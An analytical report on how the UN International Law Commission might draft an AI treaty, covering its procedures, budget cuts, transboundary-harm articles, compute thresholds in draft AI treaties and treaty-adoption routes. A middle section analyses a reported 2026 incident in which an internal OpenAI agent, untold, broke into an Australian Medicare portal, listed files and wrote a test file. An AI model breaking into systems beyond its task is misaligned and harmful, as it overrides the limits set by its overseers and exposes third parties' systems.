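The Special Rapporteur does most of the early work alone or with assistants. The first report usually surveys the existing law and outlines what the project should cover, and some also propose articles. In 2026, Louis Savadogo of Burkina Faso submitted a report on piracy that reviewed treaties, national laws and prosecutions and proposed 18 draft articles. The Commission normally considers one report per subject per session. ICLRC, a Russian legal research centre, described the two reports on non-binding agreements in 2026 as an exception.

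Members debate the report in plenary, where each can comment on the whole project. According to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026), Savadogo introduced his report on piracy on 19 May, members debated it over five days, and he summed up on 29 May. The Commission then sent ten of his articles to the Drafting Committee, a smaller group that settles the wording. The committee's membership varies with the subject, and for the immunity of state officials it had 19 of the Commission's 34 members.

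The Drafting Committee turns proposals into legal text. *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission through the Eyes* (Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin) describes arguments over whether a provision should use "shall", "should" or "may". In a treaty, "shall" imposes a duty on a state, "should" makes a recommendation and "may" gives it a choice. By mid-July the committee had agreed on six piracy articles, several of them new and inserted between Savadogo's articles.

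When the committee has finished, the plenary adopts the articles and then the commentary, which explains what each article means and what it is based on. Members go through the commentary paragraph by paragraph. In July 2026 they spent all or part of ten meetings on the commentary and related text for 17 articles on immunity. For AI, the commentary could be as important as the articles, because the Commission would have to explain there what "severe harm" means, or why it chose one test of a model's capabilities over another.

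The first reading ends when the Commission has adopted a complete set of articles with commentary in this way. The Commission then sends the set to governments for comment. It gave them until 1 December 2027 to comment on two texts adopted on first reading in 2026. For the second reading, the rapporteur writes a report on the comments, the Drafting Committee revises the articles, and the Commission adopts a final version.

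Governments can change the draft substantially at this stage. In the immunity project, the first-reading text listed six crimes for which officials would lose the immunity that covers their official acts. Sierra Leone asked in its written comments that slavery and the slave trade be added to the list, and the drafters added both, along with the crime of aggression. They also deleted an annex of treaty definitions because many states had not joined all the treaties it cited. Draft articles on AI could face the same objection if they borrowed definitions from the European Union's AI Act.

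Members try to decide by consensus, since a text carries more weight as the view of the whole Commission, but they vote when they have to. In April 2026 they provisionally adopted the article on those crimes by 23 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions, after members from India, Russia, Egypt, Nicaragua and China had spoken against it. Fedorov and colleagues, who assisted the Russian member, report his count that only 8 of the 54 delegations that addressed the article in the Sixth Committee thought it reflected existing law, while 15 thought it did not. Jalloh, who supported the article, writes that keeping and even expanding it had wider support among governments. Both accounts may be right, because a government can want a rule without believing it is already law.

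The distinction between existing law and new law is useful for an AI treaty. The immunity rapporteur, Claudio Grossman Guiloff, saw merit in not marking which provisions were which, because the articles were meant as the basis for a treaty and states would have ample opportunity to discuss them. The drafters of AI articles would likewise not need to prove that a duty to test models already exists, only to make a good case for creating one. But even 23 votes on the Commission would not oblige China, India or Russia to sign the treaty.

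Finally, the Commission recommends what the Assembly should do with the text. Under Article 23 of the Statute, it can propose that the Assembly take no action beyond publication, take note of the text or adopt it by resolution, recommend the draft to states with a view to a treaty, or call a conference to conclude one. In 2026 the Commission recommended that states develop a convention from the immunity articles "at the appropriate time", either in the Assembly or at a conference. For its text on the general principles of law, it asked only that the Assembly take note of it and circulate it.

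The model referral's deadlines, 2029 for a first draft and 2031 for a final one, would leave little spare time under this procedure. If governments had as long to comment as they have now, they would reply by December 2030, leaving one session for the second reading. The first draft would therefore have to be ready after two sessions, 2028 and 2029. That is possible, but the rapporteur would have to propose articles in the first report, and the Drafting Committee would have to work faster than it has on piracy.

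### How scientists have taken part

The Commission has no scientific members, so it consults outside experts. In the 2000s Chusei Yamada of Japan, the rapporteur on shared natural resources, asked UNESCO's hydrological programme for help, and it brought in groundwater specialists to advise him and brief the members. Their influence shows in the Commission's 2008 articles on transboundary aquifers, which define an aquifer as a permeable, water-bearing geological formation above a less permeable layer, together with the water in the formation's saturated zone.

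Shinya Murase, also of Japan, did something similar as rapporteur on the protection of the atmosphere, arranging meetings between atmospheric scientists and the members during the 2015, 2016 and 2017 sessions. In both projects, scientists explained the subject to the lawyers who wrote the rules. Under Article 16, the Secretary-General can pay for expert consultations when they are necessary and the budget allows.

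This arrangement would be harder to use for AI. Hydrologists could give Yamada a definition that would still be correct decades later, but a definition of advanced AI might be out of date before the second reading. The companies that a treaty would regulate also hold much of the relevant knowledge. The UN's scientific panel on AI would be the natural adviser, and a rapporteur would probably need its help every year.

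### Why the Commission writes fewer draft treaties

Much of the Commission's recent work has taken forms other than treaties, such as draft conclusions and guidelines. Draft conclusions explain how existing rules operate, mostly for judges and government lawyers. Guidelines recommend how states or organisations should act. The table, based on accounts by the International Law Commission and Jalloh, shows the form of the work on each subject on the programme in 2026.

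| Subject | Added | Form | Position after the 2026 session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity of state officials | 2007 | Articles | Complete, with a treaty recommendation |
| Succession of states and responsibility | 2017 | Articles, later guidelines | Abandoned |
| General principles of law | 2018 | Conclusions | Complete |
| Disputes involving international organisations | 2022 | Guidelines | First reading complete |
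| Piracy and armed robbery at sea | 2022 | Articles | Drafting under way |
| Court rulings, scholarship and other aids to identifying law | 2022 | Conclusions | First reading complete |
| Non-binding agreements | 2023 | Conclusions | Five conclusions provisionally adopted |
| Compensation for wrongful acts | 2025 | Undecided | First report debated |
| Due diligence | 2025 | Undecided | First report debated |
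| Obligations *erga omnes* | 2026 | Undecided | Rapporteur appointed |

Part of the reason is the choice of subjects, some of which, such as how to use court rulings as evidence of the law, do not need a treaty. States have also shown limited interest in turning the Commission's articles into treaties. The United Nations' *Addressing Responsibility of International Organizations, Sixth Committee Speakers Argue over Codifying Draft* describes a debate in which some delegates wanted a treaty based on one set of articles, while others preferred to use them as guidelines or keep the subject on the agenda. Commission members who expect that reaction have less reason to write articles.

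Texts that never become treaties can still influence the law. The Commission's study group on sea-level rise produced only a report, without articles or commentaries. In its advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice noted the Commission's work and reached the same conclusion as the study group, that states need not redraw their maritime charts as coastlines recede. But the Court was interpreting existing law, which contains no compute threshold or inspection system for AI, so those parts of an AI agreement would need a treaty.

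According to the United Nations' *Report of the International Law Commission* (2025), some delegations objected in 2024 to the word "shall" in a set of guidelines because guidelines are not binding, while others wanted firmer wording. If an AI referral did not specify the form of the Commission's work, its members could avoid much of this argument by choosing guidelines, leaving the sponsors with more soft law.

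### How a dispute can narrow the subject

The protection of the atmosphere is the clearest example of how hard it is for the Commission to work calmly on a subject while governments fight over it elsewhere. The Commission added the topic to its long-term programme in 2011, as states were preparing to negotiate a new climate agreement. It began work two years later, but only under a list of conditions.

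The project was not to interfere with political negotiations, including those on climate change, the ozone layer and air pollution that crosses borders. It would not deal with the liability of states and their nationals, the principle that polluters pay, the differing responsibilities of rich and poor countries, or the transfer of money and technology to developing countries. It also excluded the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protection. Murase could not cover specific substances under negotiation, such as black carbon, or try to fill gaps in existing treaties. The result had to be guidelines that imposed no new rules on those treaties.

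Similar conditions on AI would remove most of what treaty supporters want. Without liability, the articles could not establish who pays when a company's model causes harm abroad. Without precaution, they could not require developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, which was a major part of Wilson's proposal. A ban on discussing technology transfer would lose the support of developing countries, and the equivalent of the ban on discussing specific substances might be a ban on discussing compute thresholds or particular kinds of model.

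Despite the conditions on the atmosphere project, the guidelines that the Commission completed in 2021 contain a duty to protect the atmosphere and a duty to assess the environmental impact of activities likely to cause significant harm to it. These are general duties of the kind a framework convention might contain. Limits and funding remained matters for diplomats to negotiate.

Members accepted a compromise on sea-level rise similar to the one on the atmosphere. They left out the causes of climate change and responsibility for it, and agreed not to propose amendments to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. So the Commission usually seems to handle an ongoing dispute by leaving the disputed questions out of its work.

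An Assembly mandate could protect an AI project from some of this because the sponsors would write the scope, though they might still have to concede similar limits to win votes. States are already discussing AI in the Global Dialogue and autonomous weapons in separate talks, and opponents could insist that the Commission avoid both. In November 2026, some delegations accused Russia of creating parallel negotiations over a draft that did not even propose a treaty. The model referral already makes one such concession by excluding solely military systems.

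### Shorter sessions and a new membership

A full annual session of the Commission lasts twelve weeks and is held in Geneva in two parts. The last full session was in 2022. The Commission met for eleven weeks in 2023, ten in 2024, five in 2025 and eleven in 2026, a total of 37 weeks out of a possible 48.

The cut in 2025 did the most damage. The Assembly had set dates for both halves of the session and, as the United Nations records, stressed the importance of having all twelve weeks. The UN's cash shortage then eliminated the second half. Jalloh explains that losing July was so disruptive because rapporteurs use the break to write commentaries, which the secretariat translates and the members adopt in the summer. Without the second half, the Commission could not adopt finished texts because they had no translated commentaries. It postponed to 2026 the final text on general principles of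 law and the first readings on court rulings and on disputes involving international organisations. Three other subjects each got one working-group meeting instead of a full debate.

Losing a summer of work can delay a subject by more than a year. The Commission had planned to finish the first reading on court rulings in 2025, which might have allowed a second reading before its members' terms ended in 2027. Because the first reading slipped to 2026, governments now have until December 2027 to comment, and the second reading will fall to the next Commission. Jalloh, the rapporteur on that subject, may no longer be a member by then.

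Jalloh suspects that the Commission suffered more than comparable bodies because it has no budget of its own. Its money comes from the budget of the UN's Office of Legal Affairs, where its expensive annual session is an obvious target for savings. Members have asked the Assembly to consider a separate budget. States have also discussed a trust fund for voluntary contributions, but Jalloh worries that it would give rich countries influence. He argues that no donor should be able to earmark money for a particular subject or rapporteur.

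That objection would apply to the model referral, which relies on voluntary contributions to pay for technical advisers on AI. The sponsors could route the money through the Secretary-General and publish the donors' names, but it would still be earmarked for one subject. Paying for the advice from the regular budget would avoid this problem but bring back the objection about cost.

The Assembly has tried to prevent another sudden cut. The United Nations' *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026) notes that the secretariat must consult the officers of the Sixth Committee before taking exceptional measures that affect the length of the 2026 session. The session was still a week shorter than the Assembly wanted. The Commission has set dates for 2027 that again total eleven weeks.

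The Commission has some room for a new subject. It completed two projects and dropped another in 2026, leaving seven, two of which are waiting for comments from governments. Meeting time is scarcer than that number suggests. The International Law Commission's *Work Programme* (2026) set aside most of the last two and a half weeks of the session for adopting commentaries and the annual report, and gave the working group on future subjects only two meetings. An AI project would need several weeks of plenary and drafting time every year, and a request with priority would take some of that time from existing subjects.

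The members the Assembly elects in 2027, whose term begins in January 2028, would do the work. Some current members suggested extending their own terms by a year to make up for the lost weeks, but that now looks unlikely because nominations for the election opened on schedule.

A change of membership can badly hurt a project. The rapporteur on the succession of states left the Commission at the last changeover, and no one took over the role before members dropped the subject. The timing could help an AI project, since a rapporteur appointed in 2028 would have five years before the next full election. Nominations close six months before the Assembly would vote on the model referral, so governments that want the Commission to draft an AI treaty could start by nominating someone able to write one.

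## What the Commission could draft on AI

A Special Rapporteur on AI would have two sets of texts to start from. The first is the Commission's existing work on the general duties of states that host dangerous activities, such as licensing those activities and warning neighbouring states. These duties would be fairly easy to adapt. The second is the draft AI treaties by campaigners and researchers, which set numerical limits on training and create agencies to enforce them. The Commission has little to offer on the limits themselves, although it could write sensible rules for changing them.

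### The duty to prevent harm abroad

In 2001 the Commission completed 19 articles on activities that are lawful but could cause damage in another country, such as running a chemical plant near a border. The wider subject had been on its agenda since 1978. Pemmaraju, the Special Rapporteur at the time, recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that members argued for years over who should pay for accidents and finished the articles only after setting that question aside.

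Article 3 contains the central duty. A state must "take all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state breaks it by making too little effort, not merely because an accident happens. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), the standard is the care expected of a good government. The care must be proportional to the hazard, and governments have to keep up with changes in technology.

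The following articles turn this duty into a procedure. A company needs its government's permission before it starts a hazardous activity. The government bases its decision on an assessment of the possible harm, including harm abroad. If the assessment shows a significant risk, the government notifies the states likely to be affected, sends them the technical information and waits up to six months for their reply. Any of the states involved can then ask for consultations on precautions. The affected states have no veto. If the talks fail, the government may still allow the activity, but it must take their interests into account.

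The General Assembly took note of the articles without turning them into a treaty, and the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) listed no treaty based on them. Pemmaraju argues that their principles have still become customary law, which binds states without a treaty, because international courts have confirmed them. His main example is the 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment, in which the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina and negotiate with it before authorising mills on a river they share. But the two countries already had a treaty on the river, and the Court gave Argentina only a declaration that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties. A court might be more hesitant about AI, where no such treaty exists.

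### The Medicare breach, article by article

An incident in Australia shows how these duties might work for AI. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server.

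OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, using an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after it was sent. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive of Australia's "extreme concern" and complained about the delay.

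If the 2001 articles had been a treaty in force between the United States and Australia, Australia would probably have lost the argument at Article 1, which limits the articles to activities that risk harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission chose this limit to exclude harm from policies such as monetary policy. The harm has to result from a physical quality of the activity. In the Commission's example, the articles cover the risk that a weapons stockpile will explode but not the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war.

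Opening files on a distant server is hardly a physical consequence of training an AI agent. The limit to physical consequences could also exclude much worse events. If a terrorist used a model to design a pathogen, the deaths would result from the terrorist's use of the model, much as harm from stockpiled weapons results from their use. An agent that cut off a hospital's electricity would be harder to classify, since the damage would be physical but the activity behind it would be computation.

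Australia would also have needed to show a risk of significant harm under Article 2. Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious, and it must have a measurable effect on something like health, industry or property. The actual harm here seems to have been small. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, stressed that the portal held aggregated statistics, not patient records. But the Commission's articles cover the risk that a properly informed observer would have seen beforehand, including a low probability of disaster. Australia would have had a better case on the risk than on the damage, because an agent that breaks into a statistics portal without being told to might break into something more dangerous.

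If the drafters had left out the word "physical", and the risk had been high enough, the United States would have had several duties.

The United States would first have needed rules for testing AI agents. Under Article 5, a government does not have to supervise a private company's daily operations, but it must create a regulatory framework, apply it and monitor compliance. The lack of an American law on such testing would not have excused the United States. The Commission's commentary recalls the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, in which the United States accused Britain of failing to stop private shipyards from supplying warships to the Confederacy. Britain argued that it owed the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States wanted diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject", and the tribunal leaned towards the American view. It criticised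 Britain for overlooking a state's obligation to change its laws when they are inadequate.

Article 6 would have required OpenAI to get permission before running such agents, and again before any major change. A licence for a whole testing programme would be more practical than permission for each run, because OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing "billions" of evaluation and training runs. Under Article 7, OpenAI could have written the risk assessment itself, but the government would normally have had an authority evaluate it and would have accepted responsibility for the conclusions. A good assessment would have covered what an agent with internet access and few safeguards might do when a website refused its request.

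Notification is difficult to apply to AI. The Commission expected most hazardous activities to affect a few identifiable states, but an agent on the internet could cause trouble in any of more than 190. Nobody could have known before the run that Australia would be affected. Article 8 partly allows for this by requiring a government that discovers an affected state later to notify it within a reasonable time. But that duty falls on the government, and in this case the knowledge was with the company. The United States would have needed a domestic rule making OpenAI report the incident promptly. The four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email would have been hard to defend under such a rule. In emergencies, Article 17 requires a state to give notice without delay.

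Australia's strongest tool would have been Article 11. Under it, a state that has received no notice can request one by giving documented grounds for concern. During the consultations that follow, that state can ask the host to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. Australia could not have used this before September because its own systems had not detected the breach. Afterwards, it could have asked for a pause in similar training runs. But the United States could have withheld some technical information. Article 14 protects industrial secrets and data vital to national security, and much of an AI laboratory's work could fall under one or the other.

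If the two governments still disagreed, either could eventually have demanded a fact-finding commission under Article 19. Each government would appoint one member, and those two would choose a chair from another country. The governments would have to consider the findings in good faith but would not have to accept them. The commission might still have been useful, because OpenAI held most of the evidence about the agent's behaviour.

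This all assumes that OpenAI ran the agent in the United States. When two states could claim jurisdiction, the articles give priority to the state where the activity takes place, so a company that trains its models in a foreign data centre could shift the main duties to the host country. Developing countries objected to a similar burden in the 1980s. They cited the gas leak at an American-controlled plant in Bhopal, India, and argued that a host government may lack the means to assess such risks. Drafters of AI articles could avoid this problem by also placing duties on the state where the company has its headquarters.

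### Who would pay for the damage

In 2006 the Commission adopted principles on allocating loss from transboundary harm. These are recommendations rather than treaty articles, and they call on states to ensure prompt and adequate compensation for victims, normally by making the operator liable without proof of fault and requiring it to carry insurance. The Commission describes the principles in its commentary as "general and residual", so they leave room for special rules on particular activities. They have the same scope as the 2001 articles, including the limit to harm caused through physical consequences.

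Without that limit, and if the damage had been significant, Australia could have sought its costs from OpenAI without proving negligence. Recovering money from the United States would have been much harder. Under the Commission's articles on state responsibility, also from 2001, a private company's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the company was exercising governmental authority, the state directed or controlled the conduct, or the state later adopted it as its own. Nothing in the published accounts suggests any of these applied to OpenAI's agent.

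The United States would thus have been answerable only for its own failures, such as having no adequate rules. Such a failure can be enough to make a state responsible. After a fire at the Swiss chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland accepted responsibility for not regulating the industry properly. But the claimant also has to show that the government's failure caused the damage. Pemmaraju describes a 2011 opinion on seabed mining in which an international tribunal held that a state sponsoring a mining company is liable for damage by the company only if the state's neglect of its own duties caused it. If the state was careful and the company cannot pay, the victims may get nothing.

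The tribunal suggested a trust fund to cover that gap, and an AI treaty might need one because a catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer can pay. The alternative is to make the state liable even when it did nothing wrong. An earlier Special Rapporteur, Julio Barboza, tried this for hazardous activities, and opponents objected that the activities were lawful. Governments with large AI companies would probably raise the same objection. They might accept a fund more easily if the companies paid into it.

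### Adapting the duties to AI

The Commission's current project on due diligence may help with the physical limit. In 2025 it appointed Penelope Ridings as Special Rapporteur on due diligence in international law generally, not only in environmental matters. If the final text accepts that states must take care to prevent digital harm, a rapporteur on AI could build on it, but if members decide to leave digital harm out, opponents of an AI treaty could cite that decision. Members might also see AI as one example within Ridings's subject and decline to treat it separately.

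Legal opinion on extending the duty is cautious. Pemmaraju cites the scholar Akiko Takano, who argues that due diligence in environmental law can adapt to cyberattacks, and he agrees that it could "progressively be extended" to new areas. But he also suggests that some risks unconnected with physical consequences need different treatment. The International Court of Justice's 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment set out an older and narrower duty, which is not to "knowingly" let one's territory be used for acts against the rights of other states. The United States would not have breached that duty in June 2026 unless its officials knew what the agent was doing.

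Draft articles on AI could keep most of the 2001 procedure. They could require a licence for developing or testing a covered system, a risk assessment before each major step, and insurance. The articles would have to cover harm through computer systems and require incident reports to a central body as well as to known victims. They would also have to drop the six-month wait for replies from other governments, since companies release new models more often than that.

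The drafters would also have to decide how much proof the treaty should require before a system is restricted. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Righetti assumes that the burden will fall on policymakers to show that a system is dangerous. The Commission's commentary on Article 3 falls between these positions. It allows for the precautionary principle but does not require every operator to prove that an activity is safe. The choice between these approaches is a legal one, and the Commission could usefully draft the options for states.

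The 2001 articles contain no list of hazardous activities. The Commission considered putting one in an annex but decided that it would probably be incomplete and soon out of date, and that risk usually depends on how and where someone carries out the activity. An AI treaty needs a more definite test, because companies must be able to tell whether they need a licence. Most draft AI treaties use a numerical threshold.

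### What the draft AI treaties demand

The number is usually a compute threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model. Governments can also hope to find and count the chips, because they are physical objects from a small number of suppliers.

Five drafts show the range of possibilities. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) contains a short treaty text modelled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is longer and accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a conditional treaty and review Tolga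 Bilge's Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation and Cass-Beggs and colleagues' Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges.

| Draft | Scope | Thresholds | Institution | Changing the limits | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation (2023) | Training of large models | Above 10²³ FLOP, joint laboratory only; above 2.5 × 10²⁵, banned | Joint AI Safety Laboratory | Periodic revision | Larger permitted models confined to the joint laboratory |
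| Miotti's compute-cap treaty (2023) | Civilian and military AI | Above 10²¹, regulated; above 10²⁴, banned | Agency to be negotiated later | Yearly conference, later the agency | States report large concentrations of chips and negotiate an inspection protocol |
| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges (2024) | Risks of advanced AI worldwide | "Tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk, without numbers | International joint laboratory | Later protocols | Evaluations of models |
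| Conditional treaty (2025) | Advanced general-purpose AI | A compute threshold for strict oversight | Network of AI safety institutes | Flexible structure that follows research | Audits of models, security and company governance |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (2025) | Training, chips and some research | From 10²², reported in advance; above 10²⁴, banned | International Superintelligence Agency | Agency head for 30 days, then its council | Monitored chip sites and inspections |

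Treaty supporters' proposals, as reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, would begin regulation at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The Commission lacks the expertise to choose among these figures, and it is not the right body to decide how strict a treaty should be. A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, would begin at a tenth of the European Union's AI Act threshold for systemic risk, so it would prohibit models that European law currently regulates.

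The same figure can also mean different things. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do much of their training with shorter numbers, and could argue that those operations do not count. *A Tentative Draft* closes this loophole by taking the higher of two counts, one in 16-bit equivalents and the other of all operations in whatever format the developer used. Lawyers could easily miss such a loophole without technical advice.

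*A Tentative Draft* has by far the most detailed controls. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit all its training code through its government, and the new agency could monitor the run and order a pause. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the agency monitors. Countries outside the treaty could not have clusters above that size. Its writers describe many of their numbers as guesses and say they are "not well-versed in international law". They expect a real treaty to leave such details to other documents, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection procedures to agreements between each country and the IAEA.

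The conditional treaty is closer to what governments already do. It would let AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test models, pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would therefore depend heavily on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a test's wording can alter the result, and quote Britain's institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Righetti adds that a model that passes a test of dangerous knowledge is not necessarily dangerous, though one that fails is probably harmless in that respect. A state that wanted to delay a rival's model, or release its own, could use these weaknesses to dispute the test results.

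Parts of these drafts resemble the Commission's earlier work. Miotti's treaty would require states to prepare and test emergency plans, share information about dangers through a hotline, and protect whistleblowers. The Commission could write rules like these without knowing how many operations make a model dangerous.

### Why a compute threshold ages

The Commission should not put a numerical limit on training compute in its articles, because a fixed limit becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose a treaty bans training above a limit *T* because models trained with that much compute are dangerous, and each year developers need only 1/*g* as much compute to build an equally capable model. After *n* years, the limit must fall to *T* ÷ *g*ⁿ to have the same effect. If, for illustration, the compute needed halves every year (*g* = 2), a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP set in late 2027 would have to fall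 to about 6 × 10²² four years later, roughly when the Commission would finish under the model referral. If the compute needed falls by two thirds every year (*g* = 3), the limit would have to fall to about 10²².

Lowering the limit makes it harder to enforce. *A Tentative Draft* would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s to remain outside monitored facilities. Running continuously at the chips' full rated speed, such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about six weeks to reach 6 × 10²². The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall as well, which would bring more companies and universities under monitoring and give inspectors many more places to check.

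Models can also improve after their main training. Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement over whether a threshold should count later training and the compute a model uses when running. *A Tentative Draft* has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for later training, but its definition of a training run covers only processes that adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A company might make a model that complies with the limits more capable through better instructions or more computing time per question, without increasing its counted training compute.

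Alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. The number of parameters is harder to monitor than compute, and training data quality has no standard measure. A threshold based on capabilities would be closer to the danger, but developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Drafters will therefore probably keep compute as a first filter and use tests for the models it catches. They would still have to update the compute threshold often. Miotti proposes at least one review a year, while Heim and Koessler, two researchers on compute thresholds, suggest revisions as often as every couple of months.

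### A framework convention or a specific treaty

If a framework convention left compute limits to later protocols, states could join it before agreeing on the hardest questions. But each protocol needs its own ratifications, so adopting a new one every time a threshold changed would be far too slow.

Numbers such as compute thresholds fit better in a technical annex than in the main treaty, because states can agree in the treaty to let a conference or an agency change the annex without another round of ratifications. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a special majority can adopt the new limits, which bind all parties. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states must ratify. An AI treaty could likewise let its parties adjust a compute threshold without ratification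 but require ratification for an entirely new kind of restriction.

It is difficult to decide whom to trust with that power. In *A Tentative Draft*, the head of the agency could change a threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the agency's 15-member council approved it. The five permanent members of the Security Council would each have a seat but no veto, and if only ten members attended, six votes would be enough. That would be quick, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China letting six other governments set limits for its companies. Miotti's yearly conference seems less threatening, but his article on revising the thresholds contains no voting rule. If the parties could not agree, the old threshold would remain and become more lenient in practice every year.

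The treaty could avoid this by lowering the threshold on a fixed schedule unless the parties voted to stop, so that a deadlock would not favour developers. The Commission could draft such a clause well, along with the accompanying rules on majorities, objection periods and emergency powers, because these are questions of treaty law and its members know the precedents.

Villalobos and Maas argue for a hybrid treaty that combines the wide scope of a framework convention with specific obligations, and ways of carrying them out, on issues where states already agree. In their view, separate treaties on single issues would leave gaps and provide no means of developing the rules later. A pure framework provides a means of making rules but contains few at first. A hybrid would suit the Commission because its members could draft the general duties and the amendment procedure while governments and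 technical experts negotiated the annexes.

The main objection to any framework is that it may never contain more than a few binding commitments, because governments can take credit for joining and then block the protocols. States adopted the climate convention in 1992 and needed five more years to agree on binding cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified. The ozone treaties turned out better, and the Montreal Protocol followed its framework convention after only two years. Advanced AI, like ozone-damaging chemicals, has few large producers. But the chemical makers could sell substitutes, and AI companies have no obvious substitute for more capable models, so the climate precedent is probably more realistic.

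A hybrid avoids this only if states already agree on something worth making binding. They do not agree on compute limits. Incident reporting is a better candidate, because it would help victims without restricting what anyone can train. A first annex might require governments to make companies report, within 72 hours of discovery, any unauthorised access by an AI system to a foreign computer. If OpenAI had been subject to such a rule, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by mid-August, almost four weeks earlier than it did.

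## From draft articles to a treaty in force, and how long it has taken

The General Assembly does not have to act on the draft articles the Commission sends it. Governments decide, usually in the Sixth Committee, whether to start negotiating a treaty. They turned one set of articles into a treaty in 17 months but have been considering another set for 25 years.

### What the Assembly can do with finished articles

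The weakest response is to take note of the articles, which acknowledges the text without approving it. The Assembly can also postpone the decision by putting the subject on a later session's agenda, and it often does both in the same resolution.

The articles on state responsibility set out when a state has broken international law and what it then owes. The Commission finished them in 2001, after more than four decades of work, and suggested that the Assembly take note of them and consider a conference later. The Assembly took note that December and has returned to the subject every three years since. In November 2025, according to the United Nations, a working group reported on the articles and the Sixth Committee adopted another resolution on them. On the same day, it adopted one on the Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection, which deal with a state's right to bring claims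 on behalf of its citizens.

The lack of a treaty has done little harm to the rules on state responsibility. Courts regularly cite the articles as a statement of existing law. Some governments prefer not to turn them into a treaty, because a conference could reopen old compromises and a treaty with few parties might make the rules look weaker. That reasoning would not apply to most of an AI text, because most of its duties would be new, and courts could not enforce new duties that the Assembly had only noted.

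Governments can negotiate a treaty in the Sixth Committee, and the Assembly then adopts it as an annex to a resolution. They did this with the convention on attacks against diplomats in 1973 and the one on shared rivers in 1997. This requires no new body, but the committee has a full agenda each autumn, so a long negotiation needs extra sessions.

The Assembly can instead call a conference of plenipotentiaries, a meeting of delegates with authority to negotiate and adopt a treaty. In December 1967, it called one on the law of treaties, to be held in Vienna (United Nations, 2008). A conference needs its own money and preparation. It also sets its own rules of procedure, so it can allow votes that the Sixth Committee would avoid.

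### How consensus lets a few states delay

The Assembly's rules allow the Sixth Committee to vote, but the committee has a strong custom of deciding by consensus. On 21 November 2025 it adopted 16 draft resolutions and decisions, all without a vote. A government that dislikes a text can "dissociate" itself from the consensus, which records its disagreement without blocking the decision.

The custom makes sense because sponsors gain little by outvoting governments whose ratification they need. It also has support across the usual political divides. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee, Upholding Tradition of Consensus in Historic Meeting, Approves Text* records that Iran and Australia both defended it in November 2024.

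Deciding by consensus helps states that want to block a treaty. If negotiations on a regular resolution fail, the coordinator can submit a "technical rollover", which repeats the old wording with new dates. Sweden did this in 2024 with a text on the protocols to the Geneva Conventions, after weeks of talks. When the old resolution only postponed a subject, a rollover postpones it again, so a state that wants no treaty just has to prevent agreement. Sponsors can call a vote, but they would take the blame for breaking the custom of consensus and might drive away states that might otherwise join the treaty.

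### Fifteen years on crimes against humanity

Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, enslavement and torture committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. There are treaties on genocide, torture and several related crimes, but none deals solely and comprehensively with crimes against humanity (Wetzel 2026, *In Ergänzung zu Rom*). Academics began a project to write such a treaty in 2008. The Commission took up the subject in 2014 and finished a preamble and 15 articles in 2019, recommending that states turn them into a convention.

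The Assembly took note of the articles that December and decided to "continue to examine" the recommendation. It made little progress until the end of 2022, when it scheduled extra Sixth Committee sessions for the next two springs. Delegates discussed the articles there but did not negotiate the wording.

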